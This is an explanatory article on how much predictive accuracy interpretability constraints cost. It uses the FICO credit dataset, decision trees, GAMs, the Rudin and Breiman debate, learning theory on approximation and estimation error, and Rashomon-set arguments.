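# Accuracy costs and benefits of interpretability constraints on high-performance predictive models

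## What is an interpretability constraint, and what might it cost?

A predictive model uses a description of a case to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, what an image shows or which word comes next. In machine learning, a computer builds the model from past examples, and the result can range from three lines of rules to billions of numbers. An interpretability constraint restricts a model's form or training so that people can understand how it computes its predictions. Its accuracy cost is how much worse the constrained model predicts than the best unconstrained model given the same data and compute (the amount of calculation used). Researchers have argued since at least 2001 over whether that cost is usually large, usually small or often zero.

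One reason to require an interpretable model is legal. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four key factors that hurt a rejected applicant's credit score, according to *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023).

### One loan, two models

For a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning, the credit-scoring company FICO supplied anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their house. Chen, Lin and colleagues explain in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) that each record holds 23 features from credit bureau files and shows whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind on payments at least once in the first 24 months. About half did, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. *Conditional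 Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) attributes that share to how the records were sampled, so it does not describe a real loan book.

Training means searching for a model with a low loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The simplest loss assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so its average is the share of cases the model gets wrong. A lender cares about that share among future applicants. The share on the training records tends to understate it, because the search has already fitted the model to those records, so serious comparisons use records held back from training. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) reports such a gap for a model that adds together 100 small decision trees, trained on the FICO data. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter,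 was 0.83 on the training records and 0.80 on the held-back records.

A decision tree is a nested series of yes-or-no questions. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) gives one for these data that uses only the average number of months the borrower's accounts have been on file and an external risk estimate (a score on which higher means safer). If the average is above 59.5 months, the tree predicts repayment when the score exceeds 70.5. Otherwise, the score must exceed 78.5. The tree classifies everyone else as a likely defaulter. It therefore predicts repayment for an applicant with a score of 74 and an average of 80 months, but not for one with the same score and an average of 40. On unseen records, the tree was right 70.7 percent of the time.

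A neural network takes the same applicant's 23 numbers and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A network with two layers of 1,000 units, for example, has a little over a million weights and uses about a million multiplications to compute a probability of default. A person could check every multiplication and still not learn why 80 months helped. Davis and colleagues trained neural networks on the FICO data and reached 74.75 percent.

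The tree is short because a constraint made it short. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general recipe: among the permitted models, choose the one with the smallest value of

$$L(m) + C \times P(m)$$

where *m* is a candidate model, *L* is its average loss on the training records, *P* is a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to understand, and *C* sets how much loss the designer will accept for a gain in interpretability. A hard constraint can also rule some models out altogether. For the loan tree the penalty was the number of leaves (the endpoints where it makes a prediction), *C* was 0.001, and the hard constraint allowed no more than two questions in a row. An extra leaf had to correct at least 0.1 percent of the training cases, about eight borrowers, to earn its place.

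*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) describes the same idea more abstractly, as restricting the search to a subset of models that someone has judged interpretable. The best model in the subset cannot beat the best in the whole set, but the model that training finds in the subset sometimes beats the one it finds in the whole set, for reasons explained by the theory of approximation and estimation error.

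### Explanations from inside and outside the model

The million-weight network is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction because of its size or form. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also uses the term for models that a company keeps secret, such as COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Secrecy is a separate problem, since the owner could end it by publishing the formula without changing any predictions. The loan tree is an intrinsically interpretable model, one whose computation serves as its own explanation.

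A lender who prefers the network can attach a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and usually only approximates the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. Chen and colleagues describe how a credit agency may praise consumers for keeping credit usage low but also warn them that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky, which leaves them unsure whether to borrow more or less.

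An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the first model does not use race. An explanation that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time also gives the wrong output in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

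Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, since a perfect one would make the original model redundant. This is persuasive when the explanation is a simpler model of the whole network, but less so when it describes one part of the computation exactly or gives a complete but long description.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several properties that people tend to group together as "interpretability". A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan tree is easily simulatable. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton points out that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

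*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input feature, can have this property even if it has 23 curves, too many for anyone to add up in their head. The loan tree has it only partly, because it uses an external risk estimate and the data don't show how that estimate was derived. Parts that look meaningful can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

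*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution; Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Later papers use the term differently from one another. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to training and its dynamics, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to the mathematical path from input to output. Two papers can therefore use "transparent" for different properties, and the accuracy lost by requiring one is weak evidence of how much requiring the other would lose.

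### What a constraint can cost

Lower accuracy is the most discussed drawback of an interpretability constraint, but the constraint can also make training take more compute. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly, and the 23 loan features become 1,917 yes-or-no questions when each possible threshold counts as one. The search in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* took 0.2 seconds for trees of up to three questions in a row and 8.1 seconds for up to five, with accuracy on unseen records of 71.1 and 71.9 percent respectively. It ran this fast only because a boosted ensemble, itself a black box, had been used to select the thresholds likely to be useful.

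An interpretability constraint can reduce or increase running compute, the computation needed for each new prediction. A model that makes two comparisons needs far less of it than one that does a million multiplications. But some interpretable image classifiers do the ordinary work of a neural network and also compare parts of each picture with stored examples.

Interpretability constraints also require human labour, because somebody has to decide what "understandable" means for the people concerned. Rudin and colleagues warn that this may take several rounds with domain experts. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an optimisation program helped. A team can often recover accuracy by spending more search time or expert time, so a figure for accuracy loss, search time or expert time means little without the other two.

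A fair comparison holds data and compute fixed. CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm from 1984, chooses its questions one at a time and never revises them. Rudin and colleagues report that on a small benchmark called Monk 2, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4 percent of unseen cases correctly, while a modern optimising search found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.2 percent correctly. Both trees are interpretable, the smaller one more so, and the gap comes entirely from the search. Anyone who had compared the CART tree with a modern neural network would have wrongly attributed those roughly four points to interpretability. Unequal data distort the result in the same way, because a network trained on ten times as many loans might be more accurate for reasons unrelated to its form.

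The loan figures need the same caution, because the 70.7 and 74.75 percent come from separate teams with separate set-ups. The tree's figure rests on about 2,100 held-out borrowers, so chance alone could easily move it by a point. Davis and colleagues call their models proofs of concept and do not regard them as optimal, but they report that their network beat the additive model that won Chen, Rudin and others an award in the FICO competition. Rudin writes that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the same data.

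Rudin's deeper objection to fixed comparisons is that a test on a frozen dataset excludes any accuracy analysts gain in practice by reading a model, repairing the faults they find in the data, and training again. The objection is fair, but it concerns a benefit of interpretability. Measuring how much accuracy the constraint itself removes still requires holding everything else fixed.

### Three families of method

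Mechanistic methods start from a trained network and try to work out what its internal parts do. Researchers hope to describe features (what a pattern of activity inside the network stands for) and circuits (the parts of the network that carry out one particular behaviour). Studying a network this way does not change its predictions, so it loses no accuracy as long as the original stays in use. Performance drops when researchers replace parts of the network with more readable approximations and run the result. The size of the drop also indicates how much the explanation missed.

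Mathematical methods aim to prove statements that hold for every input. Chen and colleagues built a small guarantee of this kind into their loan model. The model adds risk points for each threshold (64, 71, 76 and 81) that the external risk estimate falls below, and training cannot make any of those points negative. This guarantees, without testing, that a higher estimate never raises an applicant's predicted risk if the other features stay the same. For a large network without such built-in structure, a proof has to be derived from the weights.

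Neuro-symbolic methods combine a neural network with explicit rules, logic or programs, in the hope of learning from messy data while reasoning in steps a person can read. The logical half dates back to early AI systems, which could print a trace of their inferences but proved too brittle for real-world complexity, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Davis and colleagues tried a related modern method on the loan data. For each slot in a rule, their program uses the data to learn a probability for every feature and its negation. One rule accounted for 70 percent of the records and two rules for up to 72 percent.

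### Breiman, the DARPA chart and Rudin

The statistician Leo Breiman, a co-inventor of CART, gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), where he wrote that accuracy and simplicity in prediction "are in conflict". He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests, which take a vote among many randomised trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. His evidence was a comparison on ten datasets, where the forest cut the error rate from 5.9 to 2.9 percent on breast cancer and from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on letter recognition. Breiman wrote that the goal is accurate information, so the analyst should first find the most accurate predictor and then study it to learn why it works.

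DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017 and illustrated its case with a chart in which learning performance falls as explainability rises. Neural networks are at the accurate but opaque end of the line, decision trees are at the other end, and other methods are in between. Gunning and Aha see "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, although they call the graph notional. The programme aimed to produce methods that improve on this trade-off. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

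In the 2019 journal version of her paper, Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is a narrower claim than "there is no trade-off". When the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after preprocessing. To explain this, she draws on Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well and named this the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if the set of such models is large, it probably contains one that people can understand.

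Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes may be unfaithful and that complicated inputs lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so a typing error rate of 1 percent would put at least one error in most questionnaires. When a decision can deprive someone of their liberty or a loan, the burden of proof should therefore fall on those who want to use a black box. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She accepts that some applications may need a black box, but says she has not encountered such an application.

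Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, brings the two positions closer. In Rudin's reading, Breiman's simple models were linear models and CART trees, and a CART tree is not the best tree available. The conflict between simplicity and accuracy tends to vanish on noisy problems, where identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when one of two similar borrowers loses a job. In vision and language, the input largely determines the answer, and Rudin agrees that hugely complex networks dominate there. Breiman's figures fit this fairly well. On the diabetes data, a single tree and a random forest each misclassified about a quarter of the patients, and the forest's advantage was one percentage point. Its advantage on letter recognition was nine points. But Breiman's single trees all came from CART, so it is unknown how much of that nine-point gap a better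 tree search would have closed.

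## When does theory predict a loss of accuracy?

An interpretability constraint affects accuracy in two opposite ways. It may exclude the models that predict best, which raises the error. It also leaves fewer models to choose from, which makes it less likely that a bad model will look good because it happens to fit the training data. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from random samples, separates the two effects and gives conditions under which each is larger.

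### Two kinds of error

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse yes-or-no predictions. Let *H* be the class of all models that training could produce, and *H*<sub>I</sub> the smaller class of those that somebody has judged interpretable. The judgement may depend on the task, the audience or held-back data, but not on the training examples. It applies to models as written, so a tree might pass while a network that makes identical predictions might not.

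The true error *R*(*h*) of a model *h* is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Its training error, written with a hat, is the share of the *n* training examples that it misclassifies. Suppose the examples are independent draws from the same population as the new cases, and suppose training always finds the model with the lowest training error, *ĥ*. The true error of that model has two parts:

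$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and more data cannot remove it. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data.

A constraint cannot lower the approximation error, because every model in *H*<sub>I</sub> is also in *H*. If *H* contains three models with true errors of 20, 22 and 25 percent and only the last two are interpretable, the approximation error rises from 20 to 22 percent. If the first is interpretable too, the approximation error stays at 20 percent.

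The argument about estimation error takes one more step. Let *G* be the largest gap between true and training error for any model in the class, and let *h*\* be the model with the lowest true error. Then

$$R(\hat h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + G \le \hat R(h^*) + G \le R(h^*) + 2G$$

The outer steps follow from the definition of *G*. The middle step holds because no model in the class has a lower training error than *ĥ*. The estimation error is therefore at most 2*G*. Since *G* is a maximum over all models in the class, removing models can lower *G* but never raise it.

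This argument applies only to the bound on the estimation error, and the error itself can rise. For example, if a class contains one perfect model that training always finds, the estimation error is zero. If the constraint leaves only two models, with true errors of 30 and 31 percent, training will sometimes pick the worse one, and the estimation error will be above zero.

### What a smaller class is worth

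For a class with a finite number of models, |*H*|, a standard result limits *G*. With probability at least 1 − *ε* over the draw of the training examples,

$$G \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln (2/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

For one model fixed in advance, the training error is an average of *n* independent outcomes, so it differs from the true error by more than *t* with probability at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). The probability that this happens for at least one of |*H*| models is at most |*H*| times that bound, or 2|*H*|exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this expression equal to *ε* and solving for *t* gives the formula.

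For example, a constraint might reduce a class of 2<sup>200</sup> models, each specified by 200 yes-or-no choices, to 2<sup>20</sup> models. At 95 percent confidence and with 1,000 training examples, the bound on estimation error is 0.534 for the large class and 0.187 for the small one, so the constraint lowers the bound by about 0.35. With 100,000 examples, the bounds are 0.0534 and 0.0187, a difference of only about 0.035. This benefit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, while any rise in approximation error stays the same. A constraint that adds two percentage points of approximation error would therefore improve the overall guarantee with fewer than about 300,000 examples and worsen it with more.

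These figures are bounds, not observed errors. A bound of 0.534 on the extra error is uninformative, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. The bound is much looser for large networks. If each of a million weights takes 32 bits, there are 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible networks, and with 8,000 loan records the bound comes to about 74, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Networks trained on those records were right about three times in four. The bound is tighter for the loan tree. Three questions picked from 1,917 and four leaves with two possible answers each make fewer than 2<sup>37</sup> trees, so the bound is about 0.09, assuming the thresholds were fixed in advance. The formula shows whether a change in class size or the amount of data tends to raise or lower the error, but it is a poor forecast of any particular model's error.

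Many classes contain infinitely many models, since a weight or a threshold can take any value. For these classes, theorists replace the number of models with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, *G* shrinks towards zero as the data grow, leaving only the approximation error. With enough data, a constraint therefore cannot improve the accuracy of this kind of learning, and it reduces accuracy by exactly the rise in approximation error.

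For decision trees there is now a more exact account. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, study trees that predict a number and have at most *L* leaves. They measure excess error, the average squared distance between the tree's predictions and the best possible ones. With high probability, the tree that fits the training data best has an excess error of at most a constant times

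$$E_L + C\,\frac{L \ln(nd)}{n}$$

where *E<sub>L</sub>* is the excess error of the best tree with *L* leaves, *d* is the number of features and *C* depends on the noise and the range of the outcome. The logarithm comes from counting models, as before. Each split picks one of *d* features and one of *n* observed values, so there are at most (*dn*)<sup>*L*</sup> ways to divide up the data.

More leaves lower the first term and raise the second, the estimation term, which is ten times as large for a tree with 40 leaves as for a tree with four. The result needs no assumption about the distribution of the features or the depth of the tree, though the version above does assume that extreme noise is rare. Xu and colleagues also consider the case where someone chooses *L* for readability instead of accuracy, which they regard as common in high-stakes work. The first term may then dominate. As the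 data grow, the fitted tree comes close to the best tree of that size, but more data cannot close the gap between that best tree and a model that needs more leaves.

### When the constraint helps and when it hurts

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. With far more examples than the VC dimension of the full class, estimation error is small with or without the constraint, so the result depends on approximation error. If *H*<sub>I</sub> contains a model about as good as the best in *H*, the constraint barely reduces accuracy. Otherwise it does reduce accuracy, and more data will not remove the loss. With moderate data, the constraint may reduce estimation error by more than it raises approximation error, an effect statisticians call regularisation, and the interpretable model then predicts better.

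When the best model in a class makes almost no mistakes, the bound on estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. Suppose the full class of 2<sup>200</sup> models contains a nearly perfect one and the interpretable class of 2<sup>20</sup> does not. Ignoring constants, at 10,000 examples the faster rate gives the large class a bound of about 0.014, and the slower rate gives the small class about 0.037. The interpretability constraint then raises both the error of the best available model and the bound on estimation error, even though it removes nearly all the models.

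*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes a constraint that lowers accuracy on some data and can raise it on other data. It adds a penalty that pushes a neural network towards an additive form, in which no feature changes the effect of another. On the California Housing data, every increase in additivity lowered accuracy. On two smaller datasets, an additive model could beat the unconstrained network, decisively on one about wine and marginally on one about concrete. According to the paper, on such data the interactions "were the overfitting", which is the moderate-data case above.

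A common argument for an unavoidable trade-off considers only approximation error. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a "fundamental" loss of expressivity in interpretable models, where expressivity is the range of functions that a class can represent. One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can, so a constraint cannot increase expressivity. But a lender loses accuracy only if the lost functions include one that predicts repayment better and the available data are enough to find it.

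### A short formula that is hard to find

The discussion so far has assumed that training finds the model with the lowest training error. In practice the search may stop short, which adds a third part to the error. This part, optimisation error, is the gap between the training error the search reaches and the lowest possible. The difference between CART's trees and optimised trees is an example. An interpretability constraint can make optimisation error much larger, even when a perfect interpretable model exists.

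Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example in which each case has *n* yes-or-no features and the model must be three lists of conditions joined by "or", called a three-term formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). For example, a lender's rule might approve applicants with a long credit history and a high score, or with no late payments and low debt, or with an old account and few recent inquiries. If some three-term DNF formula classifies every case correctly, the approximation error is zero, and a number of examples roughly proportional to *n* is enough to identify a good formula.

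However, no method can reliably find one in a time that grows only polynomially with *n* (as *n*² or *n*³, for example) unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

Allowing a longer formula removes the difficulty. The lender's rule is equivalent to eight statements joined by "and", each containing one condition from each of the three lists, such as "long history or no late payments or old account". The 23 yes-or-no features and their negations give 46³, or 97,336, such triples. A program can start with all of them and delete any that is false for a borrower who repaid. The triples in the true rule survive, and they are enough to reject every borrower who defaulted. After one pass through the records, the remaining triples therefore fit all the training data.

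The list may contain thousands of statements, so few people would call it interpretable. Learning it also requires more data, because the number of examples needed to guarantee a good result grows roughly as *n*³. In this example, the interpretability constraint reduces the data required and leaves the approximation error at zero, but it can make learning infeasible.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases as *n* grows, so it does not rule out fast searches on ordinary datasets. The loan trees, for example, took seconds. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that one optimal-tree program gave much sparser trees than the usual method but needed up to a hundred times as much computing time.

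### Why many good models may include a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a constraint often adds little approximation error in practice, an amount the theory above doesn't determine. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin *θ* of the lowest. If the best tree misclassifies 28 percent of the training cases and *θ* is 0.01, the set includes every tree that misclassifies at most 29 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

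The models in such a set can differ greatly in which variables they rely on. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on the FICO loan data, and most performed about equally well. When they scrambled the external risk estimate, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18 percent, but that of an additive risk model with similar accuracy rose by only 1 percent.

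The simplest theorem by Semenova and colleagues assumes that at least one model in a simple class has a true error close to that of the best model in a larger, complex class. If so, the lowest training loss in the simple class will be close to the true error of the best complex model, and an analyst can search the simple class alone. The size of the gap depends on the number of simple models and the number of examples, not on the size of the complex class. Analysts cannot check the assumption directly because it concerns true errors.

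To show why a large Rashomon set makes the assumption more likely to hold, they treat the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models. If 1 percent of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 percent probability. If only 0.1 percent are good, the sample must contain 5,156. They call the example artificial. Nobody chooses interpretable models at random, and short trees may be unusually good or bad members of the class of all trees.

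Their main argument replaces random sampling with distances between functions. For classifiers, the distance between two models can be the share of cases on which they disagree. A ball of radius *δ* contains every model within distance *δ* of the one at its centre. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The Rashomon set of the complex class is so large that several balls of radius *δ* fit inside it without overlapping.
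2. Every good complex model has a model from the simple class within distance *δ*.
3. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so each ball contains a simple model.
4. Each ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so its simple model predicts nearly as well as the best complex one. There are at least as many of these simple models as there are balls.

The proof also requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the model changes the loss only slightly. In Rudin's example, a large enough ball around a wiggly polynomial of high degree includes smoother polynomials of lower degree.

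The argument depends mostly on the second step. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one. A simple classifier that disagrees with the best model on 2 percent of cases has an error rate at most two percentage points higher, however few other good models there are. A large Rashomon set helps more when simple models are sparse, because a larger set is more likely to contain one.

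Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness assumption reasonable, since short trees can approximate deeper ones and any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. However, that single tree may be far too deep to read. Closeness is also harder to guarantee with many features. Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result for functions that, like a tree's predictions, are constant within each of *N* regions. When such functions approximate a smooth function of *d* features, the guaranteed error shrinks only as *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, so halving it takes four times as many regions with two features and over eight million times as many with 23. A tree with a handful of leaves can be close to a good complex model if only a few features matter or the true relationship is simple, but otherwise it may not be. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions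 are hard to verify on real data.

They suggest indirect signs instead. If several very different methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a demanding search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also measured Rashomon ratios as they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. On all 52 datasets they tried, training error first fell while the ratio held steady or grew, then levelled off while the ratio dropped. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

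### From noisy labels to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one cause of large Rashomon sets in real datasets is noise in the outcomes, the randomness that remains once the features are known. Their argument linking noise to simpler models has four steps.

First, noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 percent of cases, and noise then flips 20 percent of the labels at random. The model is now wrong on 26 percent of cases. These are the 8 percent that it got wrong before and whose labels stayed the same, plus the 18 percent that it got right before and whose labels flipped. The loss on each case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is the error rate times the accuracy, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

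Second, a more variable loss makes training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. The main term in their bound on the gap between the two grows with the square root of the loss's variance. In the example, this term would grow by about 46 percent if nothing else changed.

Third, an analyst who checks performance on held-back data notices the overfitting and moves to a simpler class of models. The team simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and selecting the depth of CART trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-back portions of the data. The best depth fell as the noise increased, and so did the number of trees selected for boosted ensembles.

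Fourth, simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. They prove this for trees of increasing depth under two main assumptions. Every leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and some features must be too weak to produce a good tree alone. In their calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio also fell as trees and linear models became more complex. If the simpler class has a high ratio, the ball argument suggests that an even simpler good model may exist.

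They also tested a shortcut that skips the analyst's decision. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Disagreement among good models increased on most of the datasets but stayed about the same on the FICO loan data, which they attribute to noise already in that dataset.

The third step already supports simplicity through the familiar argument about estimation error. It does not guarantee a model that people can read, since an ensemble with fewer trees may still be much too long. The fourth step concerns the fraction of models that are good, which can rise because bad models disappear, even if no new good ones appear. Semenova and colleagues say that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets more than tight theorems do. Most of their results also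 use the loss that counts mistakes. Under a loss that punishes confident errors heavily, a single outlier could determine which models count as good.

Random label flips also shrink the differences in error between models. Suppose a second model misclassifies 15 percent of the clean cases, five points more than the first. After 20 percent of the labels flip, its error is 29 percent and the first model's is 26, a difference of three points. In general, flipping a share *ρ* of the labels multiplies every difference in error by 1 − 2*ρ*, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. But the order of the models does not change, and a better complex model still has a smaller advantage, which enough data would reveal.

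Rudin has put the conclusion more strongly, saying in an interview with Scallan (2026), published as *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that "under very general conditions" simple models will perform as well as complex ones when there is noise, because the two become harder to tell apart statistically. That explanation fits problems with limited data, but it does not rule out a real difference that a much larger dataset would reveal. In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues ask the more useful question of how much simplification to expect at a given level of noise. They prove that for trees and linear models, noise acts as an implicit regulariser, much like an explicit penalty on complexity.

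### Noisy and noise-free problems

Rudin counts computer vision and language as noise-free problems, and writes that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in such problems. This limits the theory considerably. Rudin and colleagues note that it is easy to construct an extremely small Rashomon set by generating noise-free labels from a complicated function. Every mistake a simple model makes on such data is one that a better model would avoid. Noise-free problems are also where the large class can benefit from the faster 1/*n* rate. Both are reasons to expect a greater loss of accuracy from interpretable vision and language models than from interpretable loan models.

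Noise does not perfectly predict complexity, though. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is practically noise-free, yet almost any method does well on it. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the wide separation between the classes, which lets a boundary move a long way before it misclassifies anything. Many boundaries therefore work, so an image task can have a large Rashomon set without any noise.

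Language fits the division less neatly than Rudin suggests. Deciding whether a finished sentence is grammatical may be nearly noise-free, but predicting the next word is not, since people continue the same opening in many ways. Huge networks still predict the next word best, and the decomposition of error explains this better than the absence of noise does. Developers train language models on so much text that estimation error matters less, and a simple class would have a large approximation error because language has so many regularities. On this view, noise favours simple models only when there are too few data to average it out, which is more likely with a loan dataset of 10,000 records than with a text collection of trillions of words.

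### Explanations of a model already chosen

The results so far concern new models trained on data. A different theorem concerns post-hoc explanations, where the model is fixed and the task is to describe it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function *f* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f* for every possible input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Rao treats an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates the first, and proves that if

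$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a suitable constant *c*, then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If *g* matched *f* on every input, they would be the same function. The short program for *g* would then also compute *f*, and *f* could not have had the greater complexity.

The theorem concerns the complexity of the function a network computes, not the size of the network. For example, a million-weight network might learn to approve an applicant exactly when the external risk estimate is above 70. Its weights fill 32 million bits, but a one-line program computes the same function, so a one-line explanation can be perfectly accurate. The number of parameters gives only an upper limit on *K*, and because no general method can calculate *K*, nobody can usually tell how far below that limit a particular network is. The theorem therefore does not rule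 out the hope that motivates much interpretability research, that large networks contain shorter descriptions of what they do.

A short program can also be hard to understand. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random, while a long table of simple exceptions may be tedious but clear. Rao assumes rather than proves that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the mental effort of understanding a function.

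The theorem also does not establish how often the explanation errs, and the one input on which it fails might never occur. Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. The gap theorem alone is too weak to support this, since most people would call an error on one very rare input negligible. Researchers have to measure how much performance is lost when they run simplified versions of real networks.

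The theorem also does not apply to an interpretable model trained from scratch on the original outcomes, because that model does not have to reproduce another model's decisions. Rudin and colleagues draw the same distinction. An explanation has to fit the outputs of an already chosen model, which are noise-free labels from a possibly complicated function, and simplicity tends to reduce accuracy in that situation. Real loan outcomes, by contrast, are noisy, and many different models can predict them about equally well.

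Suppose a network and a new tree each predict correctly for 75 percent of borrowers but disagree on 10 percent. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and since they are equally accurate overall, each must be right in half of the disagreements. Replacing the network with the tree would therefore lose no accuracy, even though the tree would misstate the network's prediction for one borrower in ten if it were used as an explanation.

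## How large is the loss on tabular data?

Tabular data are records like the loan files, with one row per case and one column per feature. The strongest interpretable models predict almost as well on average as tuned boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Simpler interpretable models typically lose one to three points of AUC (a point is 0.01), and on a few datasets they lose far more. Since 2025, a new kind of black box has outperformed boosted trees, probably widening the gap by about a point.

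### How the strongest interpretable models work

To make a prediction, a GAM reads the height of each feature's curve at the value the case has and adds the heights together:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x_i)$$

Here *y* is the prediction, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* is its curve, *m* is the number of features and *β*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. If the model predicts a quantity such as a price, *g* leaves it unchanged. If it predicts a probability *p*, *g* converts it to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so any sum of the terms corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

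A GAM of this kind cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The pairwise version adds terms of the form *f<sub>ij</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*) for selected pairs of features. Each term is a surface that people can view as a contour map.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) gives a small example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model has one surface for class and sex, one for age and class, and one for sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. For one passenger, who died, these contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant, −0.010, gives a total of about −1.92, or a survival probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>1.92</sup>) = 13 percent. Nearly all of the total comes from the surface for age and class, which is strongly negative for adults in third class.

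An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves by boosting. Starting from a constant, the program fits a very small tree to the current errors using only the first feature and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through them all many times. The trees for each feature add up to one step-shaped curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. The program then uses FAST to find the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors, and fits a surface to each selected pair.

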